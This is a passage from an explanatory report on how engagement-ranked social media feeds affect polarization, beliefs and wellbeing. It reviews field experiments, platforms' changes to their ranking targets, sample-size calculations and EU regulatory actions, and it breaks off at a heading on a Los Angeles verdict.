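To measure beliefs, Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants started with an assigned video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. In the fourth, the researchers gave people a fixed sequence of videos that either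 stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted recommender changed which videos people chose and how long they spent watching. Neither it nor the increasingly extreme sequences had a substantial effect on people's views of the issue, their trust in the media or their feelings about the other side. The first video, which people did not choose, did affect the views of those with moderate opinions, so the method could detect persuasion.

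The difference between the recommenders may have been too small. Suppose someone picks at random from the four options, four times. With the balanced recommender, an average of two of those videos will be on the same side as the first. With the slanted one, the average is about 2.5, because choosing one video from the other side makes the recommendations favour that side instead. A difference of half a video in a session of 15 to 30 minutes is a weak treatment. People who always pick their own side would watch the same mix with either recommender.

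Liu and colleagues warn that their results don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups who are easier to influence. They also note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and that earlier versions may have been worse. The experiments count against the claim that an evening of slanted recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers. Years of such recommendations could still have an effect, or recommendations could introduce people to channels they later subscribe to, much as the X experiment suggests for followed accounts.

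### What users think other people think

Feeds may also change what people believe about each other. A user may keep her own opinion of the other party but come to think that everyone around her despises that party. William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. This gave them full control over the ranking, which no outside researcher has had on X or Facebook.

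Over eight weeks around the 2024 American election, researchers randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one was chronological. The third, which the researchers designed, reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and constructive posts higher. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

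After the election, the engagement feed contained 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content than the chronological feed, according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. People with the engagement feed also perceived about 4.5 points more dislike of the other side among users in their network. The summary reports no detectable change in how extreme their own positions on issues were.

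People on the engagement feed saw more toxic posts and, contrary to what the researchers expected, came to think their network was less accepting of such posts than it was. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxicity. This looks like a slip, because the explanation he gives in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) makes sense only if they overestimated it. His explanation is that toxic posts often draw angry replies, and a reader who sees those replies may conclude that most people disapprove.

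Earlier studies using simulated feeds seemed to show something different. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 people, who saw more moral and emotional political posts under engagement ranking, overestimated how normal it was to write them, and said they were more inclined to write such posts themselves. These people judged how common a behaviour was, while the Bluesky participants misjudged whether others approved of it. The findings can both be true, because someone may well think that a behaviour is common and that others dislike it.

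On Bluesky, unlike in the simulations, people with the engagement feed were no more likely to post, like or share toxic or emotional content. Only 13.6% of all participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% produced three quarters of that engagement. The researchers' own feed showed people less outrage and gave them a more accurate idea of what others approved of. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. But the researchers' feed had no significant effect on how much hostility people perceived. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to a platform with more conservatives.

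### Why the experiments disagree

Set side by side, the experiments differ in so many ways that their results conflict less than the headlines do.

| Experiment | What researchers changed | Time | What moved | What did not clearly move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Algorithm off | Election period | Political content, engagement | Attitudes, polarization |
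| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news, accounts followed | Affective polarization, partisanship |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | Mix of news and activists | Opinions, accounts followed |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Amount of hostile content | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | Engagement |
| YouTube copy (Liu and colleagues) | Slant of recommendations | Up to 30 minutes | Videos watched | Attitudes |
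| Bluesky, 2024 (Brady and colleagues) | Ranking rule | 8 weeks | Perceived hostility and norms | Own opinions and behaviour |

The difference between switching an algorithm on and switching it off helps explain both halves of the X experiment and the earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. Piccardi's results, in which reducing exposure to hostile posts did change how people felt, are consistent with this explanation because the treatment was different. The extension pushed hostile posts down whoever had written them, including people the user followed. A chronological feed leaves those people's posts in, even if the algorithm led the user to follow them.

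The length of exposure explains less of the difference in results. Piccardi's experiment changed people's feelings in a week, while eight weeks on Bluesky brought no detectable change in opinions. Even the longest of these experiments is short compared with the years people spend on a platform, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, at six months, is a rare attempt to run a longer one. The effects could add up over time, or people could get used to an angrier feed and stop reacting.

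The platform matters partly because algorithms differ in which political posts they promote. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of both parties, so it could shift average opinion to the right. An algorithm that showed each side more of its own material might leave average opinion unchanged but polarise users. Gauthier and colleagues add that the result could depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. They ran their experiment while Elon Musk owned X, though the Twitter experiment had found a tilt to the right before he bought the company.

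This also affects which outcome a study should measure. If an app has equal numbers of users on the left and the right, and every user moves 0.2 points to the right, average opinion shifts by 0.2. The average distance from the centre stays the same, because the right becomes more extreme and the left less so. If each side instead moves 0.2 points away from the centre, the average distance grows by 0.2 and average opinion doesn't change. The X experiment measured the first kind of movement and the test of extreme opinions on Bluesky measured the second, so their results wouldn't contradict each other even if both had come from the same platform.

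In the summer of 2023 the investigations of Trump were still in the news, and a feed also has more room to influence an opinion that is still forming than a party loyalty that many people have held for decades. Piccardi's results show that feelings about the other party can change, at least when researchers choose the content most likely to affect them.

#### Effects on a whole network

All these experiments randomised individuals, who were still surrounded by people whose feeds hadn't changed. Comparing individuals may therefore miss a ranking's effect on how a whole network divides into camps, just as it misses how creators respond. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate such an effect by simulation. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets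 between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines what each user sees, and the other whether the user retweets it.

They then replaced the algorithmic feed in the model with a chronological one and measured segregation, the degree to which politicians and outlets fall into clusters with separate audiences. Segregation fell in every simulation, by an average of 0.11 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When only a tenth of users had the chronological feed, it still fell in 86% of simulations. Users also spread their retweets over more accounts but made about 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average.

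Pisani and colleagues suggest that field experiments on chronological feeds missed this effect because they looked only at individuals. They may be right, but the model does not represent beliefs, and people who retweet a wider range of accounts have not necessarily changed their minds. The model also lets users retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, so it cannot capture the algorithm's lasting influence in the X experiment, which came from accounts that people started to follow. The simulation gives a reason to look for effects on whole networks and an estimate of one such effect.

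### Whether the effects came from chasing engagement

None of these experiments isolates reinforcement learning. Gauthier and colleagues compared a chronological feed with X's full ranking system, which also added posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Piccardi and Liu altered feeds by their own rules, and the engagement feed on Bluesky ranked posts by predicted engagement. No experiment compared a recommender trained over a long horizon with a myopic one, so they can't show whether the user tampering seen in simulations also happens to people.

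The experiments also don't show that an algorithm changed anyone's beliefs because doing so raised engagement. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on made people more engaged and more conservative, but lively posts could have caused each effect separately. Tampering with people's views would raise engagement only if those whose views changed became easier to engage, and the researchers didn't test that.

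The other experiments show little sign of it. In Piccardi's study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. People who saw extra hostility didn't use X significantly more. On Bluesky, eight weeks of extra outrage didn't make people more likely to engage with it, so a ranker would not have created keener users by showing it to them.

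But the Bluesky experiment could rule out only large changes in behaviour, because its sample was chosen to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. Kuaishou's tests can detect much smaller changes, so a platform could choose a ranking based on effects on its users that the Bluesky experiment would have missed.

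## What happens when operators change the target

Critics doubt that an operator can correct a feed by replacing one proxy with another. Facebook, YouTube and Kuaishou have replaced or modified their targets, and outside researchers have tested other rankings on real users.

### Seven levers

An operator can change a feed in at least seven ways. The table applies each to the invented posts from the first example. There, the post taunting one party's voters scored 0.283, the friend's photo 0.210 and the guide to parking fines 0.160.

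| Lever | How it works | What happens to the taunt |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting actions | Engineers change the weight on a predicted action | Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 2 lowers its score to 0.073 |
| Negative signals | The formula subtracts points for predicted hides, reports or "show less" taps | A 2% chance of a hide, with a weight of −10, lowers its score to 0.083 |
| Predicted survey answers | Some users say whether posts were worth their time, and a model predicts what everyone else would say | If 30% would say yes to the taunt, 60% to the photo and 70% to the guide, a weight of 0.4 puts the taunt last |
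| Demotion by classifier | A model recognises a kind of content and the ranker cuts its score | Halving the score to 0.14 puts the taunt last |
| Bridging-based ranking | Each post counts for as much as the less keen side approves of it | If 40% of one side and 2% of the other approve, it counts as 2% |
| Extra reward terms | Training gives some content a higher or lower reward | The model learns to propose fewer taunts |
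| User controls | Each user turns topics or sources up or down | It disappears for people who switch politics off |

Reweighting and negative signals use only behaviour that the platform already records, so they are inexpensive to run and cover every post. Surveys depend on the few people who answer them. Classifiers and bridging scores depend on a model's estimate for each post, which will sometimes be wrong.

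### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

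The company measured success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook based these values partly on behaviour, but according to KEYT it also asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful and used the answers to adjust the weights. Respondents said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But the points also depended heavily on the type, and a long comment could earn 30 points whether it was kind or angry.

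The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time on Facebook fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose. Users also found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians noticed what the formula rewarded. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. The list had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

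One Polish party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. According to CBS News, European parties said they felt forced to take extreme policy positions as well as publish provocative posts.

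These accounts come from people with something to gain by blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its nastiness. Also, nobody randomly assigned parties to the old and new formulas. But the complaints came from several countries, and they fit the models in which creators learn to make whatever the ranking rewards. Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns.

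Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a good response to the claim that the formula caused those divisions, but it doesn't address the complaint in the documents that the formula rewarded hostile posts.

#### The repairs

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how much weight Facebook gave the "angry" reaction. Facebook valued every emoji reaction at five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, people were just as active as before.

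The repair probably had so few drawbacks because angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, there were 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have contributed only about 3% as many points as likes. But they were much more common on misinformation and toxic political posts, so removing their points mainly affected posts that Facebook didn't want to promote.

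Facebook made another fix in spring 2020. Its formula had raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects. Zuckerberg declined to extend it widely if that would reduce engagement.

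When Facebook's models classified a post as bad, the company could demote it by halving its score, which was usually enough to bury it. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough for the top of the feed, so demotion failed on the posts that the formula promoted most strongly.

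Demotion could also affect the wrong posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists internal notes about inaccurate demotions and about restrictions that fell disproportionately on posts about Palestine.

People also learned to game the new metric. Until Facebook excluded single-character comments in 2020, a comment containing only a full stop could count as much as 15 likes. Cameron and colleagues also list memos about removing engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments from the metric, and about whether sticker comments should count for less. Facebook had wanted to measure meaningful contact between people, but two years later its staff were still working out which comments qualified.

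### From clicks to stars on YouTube

YouTube has replaced its main target more than once. Until 2012, its recommender favoured videos people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It then switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in a company post in 2021 that views fell by 20% immediately after the switch.

Optimising for watch time reduced the reward for tricking people into clicking, because viewers who feel tricked soon leave. But it still rewarded videos that people watch for an hour and regret. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". A model predicts the ratings of everyone who doesn't answer. The company kept clicks and watch time as signals alongside the surveys.

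Surveys of individual viewers can't identify every kind of harm, because someone may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules or misinform people in harmful ways. It used human evaluators' ratings of videos to train a model to recognise borderline content. By the end of the year, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

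That is a large fall, but YouTube chose both the definition and the measure. The figure leaves out people who reached such videos through their subscriptions, a common route to extreme channels. It also can't show how many creators changed their videos just enough for the model to miss them.

#### What other platforms had learned

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) compares the experience of several companies. The review came out of a one-day workshop where 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute debated 20 propositions. It concludes that ranking by engagement retains users better than chronological or random order, but that platforms can retain still more users by adding measures of quality or surveys about individual posts.

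The evidence on other interventions was weaker. Few people use the controls that platforms give them, but the choices made with those controls agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Changes to ranking can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but they seldom change well-being or polarization enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Some of this evidence rests on the participants' experience inside companies, which outsiders can't check.

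### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment large enough to look for those small changes in attitudes. Jonathan Stray and his colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three winners and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to test the five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election, with 9,386 American participants. Each participant's feeds were ranked by one of the five algorithms or, in the control group, by the platforms' usual ones.

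| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that a model rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Fall, not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as Texas producing more solar power than California | Fall, not statistically significant |
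| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Fall, not statistically significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of a day's posts | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a median user to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The researchers equate this with two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization, which is correct but makes a small change sound large, because the yearly rise is only 0.6 points.

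Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even with the ranking that added news.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. An index combining questions about meaningful contact, useful information and upsetting or harmful content fell by 0.038 SD. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms accounted for most of the fall, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064 SD. Both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and news about the other party may be unpleasant to read. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced polarization almost as much as Add News without a significant drop in the index, which makes it the more attractive choice for an operator.

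#### Whether engagement fell

Average active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray announced the findings under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, and adds that the rise on X keeps the average across all three about constant.

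The average across the three platforms would matter if one company owned them all, but Facebook gains nothing when people spend longer on X. The title is therefore wrong for Facebook and Reddit but right for X, where every ranking except Diverse Approval appeared to increase active time. The result on X is enough to refute the idea that less polarizing feeds always lose engagement. Stafford speculates that X's algorithm had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief, while Stray says he doesn't know the reason.

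The measured changes in time spent may also be incomplete, because the extension worked only on desktop computers. Someone who disliked the altered Facebook feed could have switched to a phone, where the old ranking still applied. The drop in desktop minutes would then overstate how much less people used Facebook.

#### How firm the result is

The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of ten tests would reach the 5% significance threshold about 40% of the time. All five rankings reduced polarization in the sample, but they shared a control group, so an unusual control group would have biased all five comparisons in the same direction. The result is more believable because Piccardi's experiment on X found a similar shift of about two points.

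Only 3,739 participants, about 40%, completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates under every ranking, which makes serious bias less likely. The altered feeds also had only a few months to change attitudes before that survey in January, about four for the two bridging rankings and about three for the others. The researchers argue that users adjust to a new ranking within roughly three months, so they expect the effect to last as long as the ranking does.

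The researchers also expect a platform to achieve more than they did, because it could change feeds on phones and give creators a reason to write constructive posts. That could happen, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the model scores as compassionate. The researchers had to remove their measure of nuance because it mostly detected long comments, even without creators gaming the score.

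### When the better feed feels worse

Reducing hostility doesn't necessarily leave people better informed. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports the controlled experiment in which ranking affected participants' beliefs. According to the University of Copenhagen, 500 liberals and conservatives first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics, such as religion and the regulation of social media. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, saw a feed of three of those arguments, and stated their beliefs again.

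Feeds that favoured posts popular with users' own political side left users with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking did. Users also rated those posts as more insightful. Bridging-based ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. Choosing posts likely to improve the group's accuracy led to more accurate judgements than random or engagement-based ranking.

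An operator that used a satisfaction survey to ask these participants which feed was most insightful would choose the one that misinformed them most. Ranking by stated preference had a related drawback on Twitter, where it filtered out political opponents.

A platform would struggle to use the accuracy ranking widely, because someone has to know, or predict well, which posts will bring people closer to the truth. That is feasible for factual forecasts that can later be checked, but much harder for arguments about religion. The experiment also measured beliefs just after people had read three posts, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a year of such feeds.

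### A campaign that taught the recommender the wrong lesson

An operator can also change what people see without changing its target. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where this went badly. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each person received at most one boosted reminder.

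The researchers compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second got a reminder. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use had disappeared.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed those people any, so it collected few responses that could correct the error. The reminders supplied those responses, and the recommender then became better at choosing videos that kept people awake.

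Several results support this. The feed shifted towards games, anime and sport, and away from civic news and books. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch gained the most on average. Live-stream viewing, which this part of the recommender doesn't control, didn't change, and neither did use among people who never opened the app at night.

But the researchers could not observe the recommender learning, and some details fit their explanation poorly. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week, from 2.03% to about 2.06%, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. If the recommender had detected a hidden taste for celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to gain the most. Perhaps people who stayed up later watched more games, and the recommender responded by suggesting more games.

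The effect is also surprisingly large. The figures imply that a single reminder nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw one only because of the boost. The researchers cannot rule out that the celebrities strengthened some users' attachment to the app.

Even if the explanation is wrong, the random assignment shows that the campaign increased the use it was meant to reduce. The celebrities urged people to close the app while its ranking still rewarded users for staying. A platform that counted how many people watched the reminders to the end might have called the campaign a success.

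### Penalising content farms during training

Kuaishou used an extra reward term to limit videos from what it calls viral content farms, accounts that mostly publish clipped and recycled videos of uneven quality. Its OneRec recommender showed many more of these videos than the older system did, unless engineers filtered them out afterwards. The engineers therefore set a maximum share for farm videos. When the share rose above that maximum, the training program multiplied each farm video's predicted-response score by a factor below 1.

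If the top video in the earlier group of four (scores 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04) comes from a content farm and the factor is 0.5, its score falls to 0.05. That is below the new group average of 0.0575, so its advantage changes from 1.3 to −0.5, and training now makes the model less likely to propose it. Because the same factor applies to all farm videos, the model can still learn which of them people prefer.

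The penalty reduced exposure to farm videos by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. Facebook also demoted unwanted posts by multiplying their scores, so Kuaishou's engineers overstate the difference when they describe this kind of control as unavailable in traditional recommenders. But a penalty in training changes which videos the model selects, leaving fewer for a later filter to remove.

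Kuaishou did not disclose the maximum share it set, so outsiders can't tell whether a fall of 9.59% was enough to reach it. The method also depends on recognising content farms, which have an incentive to look like ordinary creators. The published result doesn't show whether the farms adapted or whether better videos replaced theirs.

### What gave way, and at what price

Operators were most successful at reducing content they could recognise in a single post or video. Graphic violence on Facebook, borderline videos on YouTube and content farms on Kuaishou all became less common, and neither Facebook nor Kuaishou detected a loss of activity. People's feelings about their political opponents changed much less. The intervention that shifted them by 0.027 SD also made the feed slightly less pleasant and reduced active time on two platforms. Well-being didn't measurably improve.

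An operator that wants to reduce polarization has to measure it separately from hostile content, with a sample large enough to detect a very small change.

Every new target was also a proxy: comments for friendship, stars for satisfaction, and a model's score for compassion. Some were better than others. Removing the angry reaction improved several things Facebook cared about, whereas the 2018 formula led to complaints from users within months.

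One difference is that the 2018 formula gave 30 points for something creators could easily provoke. Setting the angry reaction to zero removed a reward, so creators had less to gain from making people angry, though they could still benefit from angry comments. Survey answers are harder to provoke because few users give them, but a creator can still make people feel well informed without informing them, as the posts that people found most insightful did in Burton's experiment.

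## Who detects the side effects and who has reason to correct them

Facebook weakened its model for suppressing posts that users called "bad for the world" because people were opening the app less often. The Chinese platform that ran the bedtime campaign wanted to reduce late-night use and didn't foresee that the campaign would increase it. From outside, both cases look like a problem that the company hasn't fixed. To tell whether a company is unable or unwilling to fix a problem, outsiders need to know what it measured and what it did about the result.

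Persuasive effects are harder to detect than late nights, because clicks and watch time don't reveal what people believe. Somebody has to ask them.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new ranking makes users more hostile to the other political side. It gives the new ranking to a random group, keeps another group on the old one, and surveys both. The number of answers it needs is

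people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in SD. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Difference to detect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge together shifted affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. A simple comparison between two equal halves of its 9,386 participants would have missed a shift that small about seven times in ten. An operator that also surveys the same people beforehand needs about 6,300 people per group instead of 17,400, if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

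Dropouts push the number of recruits needed back up. If 60% of people leave before the last survey, as they did in the Challenge, a simple comparison has to start with about 87,000 people in total. If one user in fifty accepts an invitation, the operator must invite over four million users. That is about 1% of Kuaishou's daily users, so a large platform could do it. A university team that paid each recruit $50 would spend more than $4 million on payments alone.

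The operator would also have to wait for users to adjust to a new ranking, which the Challenge's researchers think takes roughly three months. Kuaishou ran its main tests of OneRec for only a week.

Users also influence each other. If people on the old ranking pick up a third of the effect from friends on the new one, the measured difference falls from 0.03 to 0.02 SD, and the operator needs about 39,200 people per group to detect it. The operator could avoid much of this by assigning whole towns to one ranking or the other, but people in the same town tend to have similar politics, so each extra answer from a town adds less information. If 1% of the variation in answers lies between towns, the operator needs about 350 towns per group with 100 respondents in each, and about 175 even with unlimited respondents. A big country has enough towns for this, but running the same test on whole countries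 would take more countries than exist, unless earlier surveys explain much of the difference between countries.

A large platform could therefore detect a small persuasive effect, but only if it looked for one. Kuaishou's ordinary tests detect a 0.01% change in retention without surveying users. To learn about beliefs, a company has to write a survey and delay a launch for months.

### What the companies counted

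The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to look for some of these harms. Under Article 34 they must assess the risks that their recommenders create, and under Article 35 they must reduce those risks effectively.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos that its rules allow but that may do harm when someone watches many of them. The company rates the remaining risk as medium, partly on the basis of how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so, as Isola points out, you can't tell from the number of removals whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.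 TikTok also judges its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether they change the feed.

TikTok could get better evidence without a survey by counting how many users had ten or more videos about body image among their last fifty, with and without dispersion. It may have done this privately, but if so, it chose weaker evidence for its report.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, alleges similar omissions elsewhere. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it says TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar complaint about night-time use. The companies can still contest these preliminary findings. If the findings are correct, the companies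 disregarded patterns they had the data to detect, since an app's ordinary records include the time of each visit.

Platforms' records don't contain users' beliefs. Article 34 requires platforms to assess their feeds for risks to civic discourse and elections as well as to health, but the Commission's 2026 findings on TikTok's and Meta's feeds concern well-being.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders are best at measuring exposure. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) summarises two major Amnesty International studies of TikTok. They documented how the For You feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into a stream of depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also heard from teenagers and bereaved parents. This is good evidence that the feed can have this effect and that some families believe it did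 serious damage. The evidence can't establish how many users are affected, or how the same teenagers would have fared with another feed.

Researchers need to control the ranking to answer that second question. Browser extensions let them do this only on desktop computers, and Bluesky only for a fairly small and left-leaning population. Working with the company that runs a platform solves the problem of scale, but researchers then depend on the company to keep the platform running as normal, which critics of the 2020 election experiments argue Meta did not do.

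Article 40 of the DSA offers another route by letting approved researchers request a large platform's internal data to study risks in the EU. Records of what people saw and clicked would improve on the small samples that volunteers supply, but they wouldn't measure beliefs. It would be more useful to request records from an A/B test, in which the platform had already assigned feeds at random, and link them to a survey of consenting users' beliefs.

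Companies don't always cooperate. The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA on X in December 2025, a total of £104 million according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. One of the breaches was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data.

### What an engaged user is worth

In ProMarket, Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that dominant platforms have too little reason to improve their feeds. Users pay nothing, so a platform earns more by raising what advertisers will pay, and advertisers pay for attention. With strong competition, users who disliked a feed would go elsewhere, but people stay where their friends are, and a new network without those friends has little to offer. When TikTok did break into the market, YouTube and Instagram responded with similar feeds, which also maximised predicted engagement.

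Cooper and Arnao also write that some of what looks like platforms' greed may simply be a preference for the signal that is easiest to model. They do use surveys, but engagement supplies far more data.

The companies can reply that users who regret the time they spend on a platform may leave, advertisers may refuse to appear beside abuse, and bad publicity attracts regulators. Cooper and Arnao themselves report that TikTok optimises for continued use over time as well as for time spent. Facebook expected its 2018 change to reduce time on the site but went ahead, partly because staff feared that users would eventually leave.

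A calculation with invented numbers suggests how strong this reply could be. Each user brings in $50 a year, and 90% of users stay from one year to the next. Ignoring interest, a user is worth $50/(1 − 0.90), or $500. A calmer feed that cuts viewing and revenue by 2% lowers this to $490. If it also raises retention to 90.2%, the value returns to $500. With these numbers, a patient company should accept the 2% loss if retention rises by more than 0.2 percentage points.

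But the company may never discover that gain. The loss of viewing shows up within days, whereas detecting a rise from 90% to 90.2% takes about 350,000 users in each group and a full year. Companies seldom run tests that long, so even a firm that wanted to maximise long-term profit could reject the calmer feed.

Commercial pressure gives platforms the least reason to correct persuasive side effects. A user who regrets spending an hour watching videos of street fights may delete the app, but one whose feed has convinced her that immigration is the country's most urgent problem will probably feel better informed, so she has no reason to leave or complain. Her change of mind may affect other people through her vote, but they have no control over whether she keeps using the platform.

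Cooper and Arnao argue for more competition because rival apps would try to give users what they want, which should reduce regret. But when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection filtered out political opponents, and competing apps might well do the same.

### What courts and governments have asked for

Courts and regulators could give companies a reason to correct the side effects, which the market doesn't. The main actions of 2026 differ widely in what they demand of the ranking itself.

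| Action | Demand on the ranking | Other demands | Harm at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, March | None | Damages | Addiction and one user's mental health |
| European Commission on TikTok, February | "Adapting" the recommender | Screen-time breaks, limits on infinite scroll | Compulsive use |
| European Commission on Instagram and Facebook, July | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Breaks, autoplay and infinite scroll off by default | Compulsive use |
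| European Commission on TikTok, November | Stop using viewing time, rely more on stated wishes, test regularly | Better user controls | Harm to mental health from repeated content |
| Australia's draft bill, September | None for users who keep recommendations | A choice of feed, protection of children | Lack of choice, harmful content |

#### The Los Angeles verdict

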